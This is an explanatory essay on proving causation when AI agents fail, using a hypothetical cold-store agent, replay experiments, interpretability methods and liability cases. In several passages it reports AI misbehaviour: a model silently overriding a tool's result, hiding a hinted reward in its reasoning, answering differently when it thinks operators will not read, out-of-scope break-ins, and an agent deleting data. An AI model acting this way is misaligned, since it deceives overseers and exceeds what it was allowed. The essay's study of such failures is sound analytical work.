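With discharges of 50 units, the ordinary test is enough. Stopping either plant would have saved the fish, so each caused the whole loss.

With 90 units each, either plant alone would have killed the fish. The deleted database case has the same structure. Bailey (2018), in *‘Material contribution’ after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, treats harms that have more than enough causes as the difficult cases.

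Only the row with three plants fits Mishcon de Reya's summary of the rule, under which no individual contribution was necessary or sufficient. Two equal discharges cannot fit it, because if neither crosses the threshold alone, removing either one brings the river back below it, so both are necessary. With three plants, any one could have stopped discharging without saving the fish, and none could have killed them alone. Holt (2026), in *Material contribution*, considers using the same tests against those who damage the climate, where there are far more contributors.

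In practice, the principle may matter most when nobody knows which row applies. Few rivers have a precise threshold, and a plant's records may be poor. A claimant who can prove that both plants polluted the river, but not whether one discharge would have been enough on its own, has a much better chance under material contribution than under the but-for test.

Using AI does not change this arithmetic, but it may change who counts as a wrongdoer. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) writes that the principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have happened but for what they did collectively. Suppose each plant discharges 90 units, but the AI plant's operator took all reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising its system. The other plant is then the only wrongdoer, and because the fish would have died without its waste, it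 would escape liability on Mandagere's account. Whether the plant run by people has to pay would therefore depend on how carefully the other plant's operator had managed its AI system.

A court might not adopt that limit, which looks stricter than the approach in some older cases. In *Bonnington*, the employer was the only wrongdoer, and part of the dust did not come from its breach of duty.

How much a defendant owes for a harm it helped cause also depends on whether the injury can be divided. A party that materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it, according to an account of a 2023 case about Parkinson's disease by ICLR, a publisher of law reports. For diseases that get worse with each exposure, courts hold each defendant liable only for its own part, even if the division is rough.

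### Compared with what?

So far, the cold-store calculation has compared the agent's silence with an alarm at midnight. That comparison assumes a *baseline*, meaning the alternative against which one measures the agent's actual conduct. Other baselines give other figures for the same night:

| Baseline | What would have happened to the $800,000 of stock | Cost of the agent's failure |
|---|---|---|
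| Nothing in the agent's place | Spoiled anyway | $0 |
| The agent working properly | Saved | $800,000 |
| A night watchman who would have noticed the door on 7 nights in 10 | Saved with a probability of 70% | $560,000 expected |

The watchman's figure is 0.7 × $800,000, assuming that he makes his round at midnight and shuts the door whenever he notices it is open. This is an average. On any particular night he either notices or doesn't, so the agent's failure cost either $800,000 or nothing.

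Comparing the agent with no AI measures what the technology added, which a regulator would want to know when deciding whether to allow such agents. But as a test of one failure, the comparison is far too lenient on safety devices. By the same standard, a lifeguard who sleeps through a drowning did no harm, since the beach might have had no lifeguard. People swim there because they expect a lifeguard, just as the store sent its night staff home because it had the agent. "No AI" is also ambiguous, since a cheap alarm that goes off at a fixed temperature involves no AI and would have saved the $800,000.

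A properly working agent is the natural baseline for a complaint about the product. The store paid for something that would raise an alarm, and the customer lost $800,000 because it did not. The calculation depends on what "properly" means, since even a very well-made agent might wrongly dismiss a true reading on 1 night in 20. Measured against that agent, the expected loss from the failure is 0.95 × $800,000, or $760,000. Negligence law requires reasonable care rather than perfection, which favours using the well-made but fallible agent as the standard.

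The watchman is the right comparison if the complaint is that the store replaced him. This comparison also avoids holding a machine to a higher standard than a person. But the AI's share then depends on how good the imaginary watchman is. If he would notice the door on only 1 night in 10, the agent's expected cost would fall to $80,000.

This baseline can also lead people to confuse a good policy with a harmless failure. If the agent catches an open door on 19 nights in 20, then over 20 such nights it would miss one, at a cost of $800,000, while the watchman would miss six, at a cost of $4,800,000. The store was right to install the agent, but the savings on other nights do not compensate the customer whose stock spoiled on the night it failed.

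The alleged fault offers a way to choose the baseline. In a negligence claim, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had not broken its duty. If the customer accuses the developer of careless design, the comparison is with a carefully designed agent. If the customer accuses the store of relying on an agent when it should have kept a person on duty, the comparison is with the watchman. The baseline can also be work done with AI. The Taskforce thinks a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI, and Mills & Reeve cite its example of a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is very good at finding tumours. The court would compare that radiologist's reading of a scan with a reading made using the system.

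An English court would not normally award the $560,000, because it decides on the *balance of probabilities*, under which anything more likely than not counts as proved. Since the watchman would probably have noticed the door, the customer could recover the full $800,000. If he would have noticed on only 4 nights in 10, the expected cost would be $320,000, but the customer would probably recover nothing. In a passage that Davison quotes, Lord Phillips acknowledged that under this standard some defendants pay for damage they did not cause, while others avoid liability for damage they did cause.

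### Running the night again

Investigators can only estimate a human watchman's 7 nights in 10 from past behaviour. They can sometimes put a software agent back in the same situation and see what it does. In a *replay experiment*, they rerun the system with one input changed and compare the results. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects such evidence, including simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, to help prove causation. Anthropic used replay experiments to study its models' break-ins, rerunning edited transcripts.

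Suppose the developer claims that the agent stayed silent because the temperature sensor had given two false readings that month, which the store had failed to have repaired. The investigators could test this as follows:

1. Restore the exact version of the agent, with its settings, instructions and everything it had received up to midnight.
2. Run it many times without changing anything, and count how often it sends no alarm.
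3. Remove the two false readings from its records, leave everything else alone, and run it the same number of times.
4. Compare the counts.

The unchanged runs are necessary because a language model's output is usually partly random. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then samples one. The same input can therefore produce an alarm on one run and none on the next, so a single re-run that ends in an alarm proves very little. Even when developers turn this sampling off, small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change the output.

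Suppose the agent is silent in 90 of 100 unchanged runs and in 20 of 100 runs without the false readings. The false readings clearly made silence more likely. But the agent was silent that night, and we need to know whether it would have raised the alarm without them.

The counts give only a range, because nobody can match each unchanged run with the changed run that would have taken its place. Only 20 changed runs were silent, so at most 20 of the 90 silent unchanged runs would have stayed silent without the false readings. At least 70 of the 90, or 78%, would therefore have turned into alarms. Even if all 10 unchanged runs that ended in an alarm would have turned silent, the other 10 silent changed runs must come from the original 90, so at most 80, or 89%, would have turned into alarms.

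So the probability that the false readings made the difference is between 78% and 89%, well above the civil standard of proof. If the agent had been silent in 60 of the changed runs, the range would be 33% to 44%, and the claim would fail. With 50 silent runs, the range would be 44% to 56%, and the experiment would not settle the matter. With only 100 runs of each kind, chance could also easily make a count several runs too high or too low, so a close case needs many more runs.

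The design of the experiment matters as much as the number of runs. If the agent responds to a changed input by checking another sensor, someone has to supply a realistic reading, and choosing a convenient one could decide the result. Deleting the false readings may also leave a repair note that no longer makes sense, and that note could itself affect the agent's behaviour. Each side's expert should be able to run the other side's version of the experiment.

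Investigators can test a person's decision the same way. They could restore the false readings and add one instruction telling the agent to alert someone whenever it discounts a sensor. If the agent then stays silent in only 2 of 100 runs, the instruction would have turned at least 88 of the 90 silent runs (98%) into alarms. The customer would then have strong evidence that leaving out the instruction cost it the $800,000, but would still have to show that whoever left it out was careless.

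## Tracing the failure inside the AI system

A replay experiment can show that the cold-store agent would probably have raised the alarm if its records had been different. *Technical attribution* goes further and looks for the part of an AI system that produced a bad output. The customer needs this because different people supply the different parts. The agent's silence could have come from:

- a user's input, such as a message from the technician telling the agent to ignore that sensor
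- the deployer's instructions and settings, which the store chose
- a tool or data source, such as a sensor that a maintenance firm had failed to repair
- what the model learned in training, which leads to the developer or to the company whose general-purpose model the developer built on

Finding the source tells the customer whose conduct to examine, though not whether anyone was careless. Researchers have four main techniques:

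| Technique | Question | What researchers change | What they measure | How they check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Which part of the input did the output depend on? | Instructions, messages or tool results | How likely the same output is afterwards | Rerun the system without the parts that scored highest |
| Activation patching and ablation | Which part of the model's internal state carried the effect? | A piece of that state, which they swap or remove | Whether the output changes | Repeat the swap in the opposite direction |
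| Attribution graphs | By what steps did the model get from input to output? | Nothing at first; they trace the steps in a more readable copy of the model | The strength of each link between steps | Suppress those steps in the real model |
| Training-data attribution | Which training examples produced the behaviour? | The training data, in practice or by estimate | How the behaviour changes | Retrain without those examples |

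### Changing the input

The simplest form of input attribution is to delete part of the input and run the system again. xAI did this in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had run "multiple ablations" on Grok's instructions and found three lines responsible. These lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had accidentally restored the lines from old instructions and was live for 16 hours.

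xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Deleting lines can support the first half of that claim but not the second. If the posts stopped when the lines went, the lines were necessary, but the model may have been necessary too. To find out, xAI could have given the same lines to other models and seen whether they also posted extremist content. The distinction had little bearing on who should answer for Grok, since xAI both built the model and wrote the instructions. In the cold store, the settings belong to one company and the model to another.

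The position of an instruction can also affect whether a model follows it. When Anthropic studied its models' break-ins, it inserted into the Claude Mythos 5 transcript a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. So if the store did tell its agent to report doubtful readings, investigators need to know how much text the agent had read since then.

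Rerunning a long transcript once for every line takes a lot of compute, so many tools calculate a score for each input instead. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of these scores can mislead. Methods in this family are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and an average output, and *linear*, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores.

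An example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that sensors have zero, two or four false readings a month, equally often, and that two agents respond to them as follows:

| False readings that month | Agent A stays silent | Agent B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 (the actual number) | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

If nothing else varies, a complete method gives the false readings a score of 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points for both agents. But without the false readings, agent A would be silent only 20% of the time, while agent B would always be silent. The developer can blame the unrepaired sensor if it sold agent A, but not if it sold agent B. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a test relying on such scores alone may do no better than random guessing. Their theorem doesn't limit replay, which measures the change directly.

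*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about ranking inputs that carry overlapping information, such as two thermometers in the same room. Two equally accurate models may rely on different thermometers, so a single ranking for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the thermometers unranked. This is a serious problem for claims about a whole product line, but less so for a claim about the one agent that was running when the harm occurred.

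### Changing the model's internal state

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each producing long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Ablation* removes some of these numbers or sets them to a neutral value. In *activation patching*, researchers replace some activations with those from another run and check whether the output changes.

In a simple example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". To test whether the model had first worked out "Texas", they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, which they had found using a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It must have used the state as a step, because a memorised link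 between Dallas and Austin would not have produced California's capital.

The same approach could distinguish between explanations of the agent's silence that look identical from outside. Investigators would start with the silent run from the actual night and a second run without the false readings, in which the agent raised an alarm. If they copied the activity representing "this sensor is faulty" from the silent run into the second run and the alarm disappeared, the agent's mistake was in how it interpreted the reading. If that changed nothing, but copying the activity behind "do not disturb anyone at night" did stop the alarm, the agent may have understood the danger and kept quiet anyway. Finding the right activity to copy is hard because it is not labelled.

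### When another component takes over

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because other components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found this in attention layers, which move information between words. When one layer was disabled, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this *self-repair* in many later layers of different models, although it was imperfect and noisy.

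Suppose one component adds 10 points to the agent's score for staying silent. When researchers remove it, a backup that had been contributing nothing adds 7. The score falls by only 3, so ablation underestimates the first component's contribution by 70%.

This is the problem of two sufficient causes again. Removing the component changes little because another takes over its function, just as stopping the agent's command would not have saved a database that an engineer was also wiping. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that had the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate once it is gone. For an event that has already happened, the NESS test points to the component that had the effect, because a backup that was idle that night was not among the actual conditions that produced the silence. If both components were active and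 each was sufficient, both were causes.

Researchers have found some ways around self-repair. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from repeating a name it had just read. They had to alter roughly 3–10% of its attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and suspected that other heads were compensating. When they froze the attention patterns of those other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work that finds backup components by removing the main ones and then ablating again.

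The result also depends on the direction of the patch. If two active components are each enough to keep the agent silent, correcting only one of them in the silent run changes nothing. But copying either one from the silent run into the run that ended in an alarm prevents the alarm, so both show up as causes. An expert who reports only the first test could truthfully tell a court that a component made no difference, even though it was enough by itself to keep the agent silent.

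### Attribution graphs

Patching requires some idea of where to look. An *attribution graph* helps with this by mapping the route from the input to one particular piece of output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one like this:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model, made of *features*, which are units that tend to match a recognisable concept such as "Texas".
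2. Run the prompt and note which features are active. Add correction terms, called *error nodes*, for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Draw an arrow from each feature to every later one it affects. The arrow's weight is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the weights arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
4. Remove the arrows and features that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation.
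5. Group similar features by hand, then suppress them in the real model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement rather than the original model. For a small test model, the best replacement's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

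Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those successes captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Later work has filled some gaps. The first graphs could not explain why a model attended to one part of its input rather than another. For example, when a model answered B to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B. Kamath and colleagues extended the method to attention and found features marking the correct answer, which drew the model's attention to that option.

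Another gap is a bigger problem in the cold store case. The graphs normally show only active features, but sometimes the explanation lies in a feature that something else suppressed. The missing alarm may be such a case, since we need to explain why "raise the alarm" never became active. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by comparing pairs of prompts, which here would mean comparing the night the agent raised no alarm with a similar night when it did call for help.

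The closest published parallel to the agent's mistake comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the model to do some arithmetic with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

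The researchers first used a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models that turns activations into a written description and then tries to rebuild the activations from it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The model's answer was right in this test, but an agent that overrides an instrument with its own expectations, without saying so, will also do this when the instrument is right.

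Training may not fully explain this. The model was also told in its instructions that the user could not see the tool's output, which may have made it more likely to leave out the conflict. A graph shows the steps the model took on one prompt, but finding out whether the instructions led it to take those steps would require running the prompt again without them.

Autoencoder descriptions also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often include made-up details about the text the model has read, though the general themes are more reliable. Anthropic used the same tool on Claude Mythos 5's activations in its published investigation of the break-ins, and concluded only that the evidence "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

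The methods are becoming less labor-intensive. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping that people used to do by hand. On a task like the Dallas question, it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) traces a model's breakdown into repetitive text through a 14-turn conversation. That is closer to the length of a real agent's records, but it was a single case study.

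Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Anyone who can use the same version of an agent can delete an instruction and rerun the agent, but patching and graphs require access to the model's internal numbers. The tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) work on models that anyone can download. If the store's agent runs on a closed model, the customer's expert would need help from the company that controls the model, which may itself have to pay damages.

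### Tracing behaviour back to training data

If the fault lies in what the model learned, the next step is to find which training examples caused it. The ideal method is the but-for test again, which here means removing the suspect examples, retraining the model from scratch and checking whether the behaviour disappears. This is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers use estimates. *Influence functions*, for example, approximate how much the probability of an output would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight.

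Investigators can also work backwards from the behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. Autoencoder descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated training questions into English but not the answers, and they later found training data like that.

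This is good evidence because it includes a specific prediction that turned out to be right, though retraining without the faulty examples would provide stronger evidence. A finding about training can matter so much to a claimant because, if it traces the failure to a person's mistake in preparing the data, a court can ask whether a careful developer would have caught it.

Often there is no such mistake. Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident and could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. More alignment training did reduce the biased reasoning. The customer might therefore be able to show that different training would have prevented the agent's silence, but be unable to name anything the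 developer did wrong.

### Which agent and which step?

Many AI systems consist of several agents, possibly from different suppliers, that pass work to one another. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models can find the source of a failure in such systems. It has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems.

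The benchmark defines a *decisive error* by applying a but-for test to each mistaken step. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the record that results when agent *i*'s mistaken action at step *t* is replaced with a correct one and the later steps adjust. The mistake is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark's answer is the earliest one.

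Choosing the earliest mistake is a convention, and it could decide who pays. Suppose one cold-store agent wrongly labels the reading a fault, and a second agent, whose job is to check such labels, approves it. Correcting either mistake would have saved the $800,000 of stock. The benchmark would attribute the loss to the first agent only because it acted first. If different companies supplied the agents, the second agent's supplier could avoid paying.

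People find the task hard too. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels before discussing them. Some of the "errors" that automated methods make may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

In 2025 the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for the right step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improves on this by mapping how the steps influence one another before a model chooses. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models for the answer:

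| Approach | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | Automatically generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | Hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Hand-built system | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Hand-built system | 78.6% | 39.3% |

The last two rows appear to come from only 28 records, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Still, models have become much better at tracing failures in a year and a half. The hand-built system's records are longer, and even the best result on them misses the right step more than half the time. On a different set of failures, *ASCon* (2026), a model trained to trace failures, names the right agent 81.6% of the time and the right step 63.9% of the time.

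Naming the right agent doesn't show that a model has found the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when it read whole records from the hand-built system, chose the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A court that wanted to know only which supplier to look at might never notice the error.

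A model's activations may also contain more information about a failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the activations of small models as they processed the records. With one of these models, the probe found the right step 47.6% of the time on the automatically generated systems, compared with 14.3% at best when the researchers asked the model directly. This comparison favours the probe because only the probe had been trained on labelled failures.

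A human or machine judge that only reads the record has to guess what would have happened if a step had been different. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes changing the step and rerunning the system from there many times. He warns that the decision to take a harmful action is usually made at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In the cold store, the decision might have come days earlier, when the agent marked the sensor as unreliable. So far, Shah has validated the method on artificial models with known causes.

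*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. This makes the cause of each failure certain, but the benchmark leaves out cases with two mistakes, where people are most likely to disagree.

Replay results can also be ambiguous. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if fixing the chosen step rescues the run, but notes that this step need not be the earliest cause. A later agent might have been able to repair damage it did nothing to create.

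### The agent's written reasoning

The agent probably also left an explanation. Suppose it wrote at midnight that the reading was another sensor fault, like the two earlier that month. This would be good evidence that the agent had received the two false readings, but weaker evidence that they caused its silence.

A model can act on a reason without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in its activations, it gave odd numbers more often, so the hint was affecting its answers.

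A model's answers also depend on who it expects to read them. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at various points to ask whether the model's actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it acknowledged some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually took the acknowledgment back.

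Written reasoning is still useful, because later steps depend on it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that removes pieces of the reasoning one at a time and estimates how each affects the probability of what follows. An investigator could use a similar method to see whether the sentence about a sensor fault made the agent less likely to raise the alarm, or whether the agent was already going to stay silent.

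Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more in practice than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a reason to read them first. But in a dispute about money, an agent's statement that the sensor was to blame should carry little weight until someone has rerun that night's events without the false readings.

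### The store's settings or the developer's training?

Suppose that the store had set the agent to avoid unnecessary night-time call-outs. The developer blames that setting for the silence, and the store blames the developer's training. The investigators have an earlier version of the agent, from before the developer's final round of training, so they can test both explanations together. They run the night 100 times in each of four combinations and count the silences:

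| | With the store's setting | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as sold | 90 | 25 |
| Agent before its final training | 15 | 10 |

Removing the setting would have turned at least 65 of the 90 silent runs (72%) into alarms, and undoing the final training would have turned at least 75 (83%) into alarms. The setting and the final training were therefore each probably necessary for the agent's silence. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two effects overlap, like those of the open door and the missing alarm. If the agent as sold had been silent 88 times without the setting, the store's choice would hardly have mattered, and the investigators could have concentrated on the developer.

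Once both causes are established, what happened inside the model matters more. The setting might have made the agent less willing to phone someone about a reading it accepted as real. In that case the setting did more or less what its name suggests, and the store should perhaps have seen the danger. Or a setting about phone calls might have changed how the agent interpreted the thermometer. No warehouse manager would expect that, and the developer was much better placed to discover it. Patching could help distinguish these two possibilities if the developer gave investigators access to the model.

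These methods all divide up causes on the AI side. They can help show whether the agent's silence traces back to the store, the developer or the maintenance firm, but they do not compare the agent's contribution with the technician's. The open door is the same in every run, and the agent's activations would be identical if a broken latch, rather than the technician, had left the door open. Even if the investigators fully explain why the agent stayed silent, somebody will still have to divide the $800,000 between its silence and the open door.

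## Deciding whether a later act displaces an earlier one

The technician may argue that the $800,000 should not be divided between the open door and the agent's silence at all, because the technician's responsibility ended once the agent saw the high reading and dismissed it. In legal terms, the agent's failure would be a *superseding cause*, a later act that relieves an earlier actor of responsibility for the harm. English lawyers call this an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. If the argument succeeded, the open door would still be a cause in fact of the whole $1,000,000 loss, but a legal cause of only the first $200,000.

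### Three tests for a break in the chain

Under the *foreseeability* test, a court asks whether a reasonable person in the earlier actor's position could have expected something like the later act. Other people's carelessness is usually easy to foresee, and sabotage much less so. The answer depends heavily on how specifically one describes the event. Anyone can foresee that an alarm might fail, but hardly anyone would foresee the same failure described as a language model dismissing a true reading because of two false ones earlier in the month.

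The *scope of the risk* test depends on why the earlier conduct was careless. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because it might go off, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. The same reasoning can keep an earlier actor liable after a crime. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took her jewellery. The decorator was liable because the risk of theft was what made leaving the house unlocked careless.

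Hart and Honoré, whose work Wright developed into the NESS test, started from how people ordinarily talk about causes. They argued that we trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and normally stop there. If one person leaves matches on a table and another uses them to burn down the house, the second person caused the fire. Acts done by mistake, under pressure or by someone too young to understand them do not displace an earlier act in this way. The decorator's case is awkward for this view because the thief acted freely. Hart and Honoré treated such cases separately, as cases of wrongly giving another person an opportunity to do harm.

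Human and AI acts can come in either order, and the tests give somewhat different answers:

| Test | A person approves or ignores what an AI produced | An AI acts on what a person set up |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | The chain usually holds, because developers know that busy people approve things without checking | The chain holds if that kind of act was foreseeable |
| Scope of the risk | The chain holds if the AI was unsafe because its errors could get past a reviewer | The chain holds if the set-up was careless because of what an AI might do with it |
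| Free and informed act | The chain breaks only if the person understood the danger and went ahead anyway | The chain holds, because no human made the later decision |

Suppose the cold-store agent had messaged the on-call manager at midnight, "Sensor 4 faulty again. Dismiss?", without mentioning that readings from two other sensors were also rising, and she had tapped "yes". Her choice would have been free but not informed. Suppose instead that the message had shown all three readings and warned that stock would spoil within the hour, and she had gone back to sleep. She would have known enough, but the agent would also have done its job, so the developer would hardly need to argue that her inaction broke the causal chain.

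The order was reversed in the PocketOS incident, where somebody left an access token in a file and an agent later used it to delete data. Leaving a token in a file is risky partly because somebody or something may use it, so the deletion falls within the scope of that risk. On Hart and Honoré's view, though, a human vandal who used the same token might have broken the causal chain, while the agent could not.

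### Comparing an AI with a child

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement reaches much the same result by comparing an autonomous AI with a human child. Mandagere explains that courts do not usually treat a child's limited autonomy as breaking the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately and voluntarily.

The comparison is odd in one respect, since many AI systems now outperform adult professionals. A better reason for the rule may be that somebody has to answer for the harm. Freshfields notes that autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions, which suggests they can break the chain of causation, but that it is not always clear anyone could then be held legally responsible. The Taskforce concludes that developers or deployers are very likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

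This helps explain why the Taskforce links greater autonomy to developer liability. The less a person supervises a system, the fewer human decisions come between the developer's work and the harm, so the developer has fewer people to blame. According to interface, a European think tank, UK law on self-driving vehicles similarly moves responsibility from drivers towards manufacturers and software developers as vehicles become more autonomous.

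The link may weaken when an agent is very autonomous, because such an agent also does more things that nobody expected. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce acknowledged courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. According to the Law Gazette, the Statement also warned of possible "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove causation.

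### Misuse by a bad actor

When a human deliberately misuses an AI, by contrast, the Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer surely knows that criminals use knives, but it is not generally liable for stabbings because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. Pinsent Masons reports that a developer or deployer becomes liable only if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for either to be liable.

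A&O Shearman doubts that the knife analogy is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, since misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also refuse a request or close an account, whereas a knife maker cannot stop a particular stabbing. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it loses most of that power and is closer to the knife maker's position.

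A developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger", although the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a company sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. The Court of Appeal held that the company arguably owed a duty of care, even though other people ran the yards.

### Professionals who rely on a tool

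A supplier may remain responsible for harm caused by an AI's output even after review by a professional who is trained, paid to check and free to disagree. Mandagere reports that the Legal Statement cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), on how liability can be split between a doctor and a supplier. A patient's breast implant had ruptured, and Dow had not adequately warned her surgeon despite receiving reports of unexplained ruptures. A manufacturer in Canada can sometimes meet its duty to patients by warning their doctors, but the Supreme Court held that the warning must leave the doctor knowing roughly as much as the manufacturer.

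Dow also argued that the surgeon might not have passed on a warning. This is the same excuse as in the muted siren example, where each party points to the other's failure. The Court rejected it and held that the patient did not have to prove what the surgeon would have done.

A developer of software that reads medical scans is in a similar position to Dow if testing has shown which tumours its product misses. Radiologists' approval of a scan is not informed unless the developer tells them about these tumours. The Taskforce thinks such a developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, be hard for radiologists to detect and cause harm.

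Human review can be a weak safeguard against software errors. Suppose the software misses 100 tumours a year. Radiologists working alone would have found 60 of them, but when they review scans that the software has already marked as clear, they find only 10. As a result, 50 patients go undiagnosed who would have been diagnosed without the software, even though a radiologist reviewed every scan. If the developer could have learned this from testing, it should not escape liability because a radiologist approved the scans.

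The fairer way to decide whether approval breaks the chain is to look at what the reviewer knew and whether they had time to use that knowledge. A fixed rule that approval never breaks the chain would make a developer pay even if it had clearly described the weakness and a radiologist had ignored the warning. What the developer promised matters too. A company that advertises its software as better than specialists has little basis for blaming a specialist who deferred to it. Kim asks whether a "reasonable" user of AI is a trusting or a sceptical one, and cites evidence that human-like features make people trust autonomous vehicles more.

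### *Raine v OpenAI*

The problem is hardest when the later act is the victim's own. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

The family claims that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds the accusation that the company released GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety. The family therefore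 traces the death to decisions that people at OpenAI made before Adam's conversations began.

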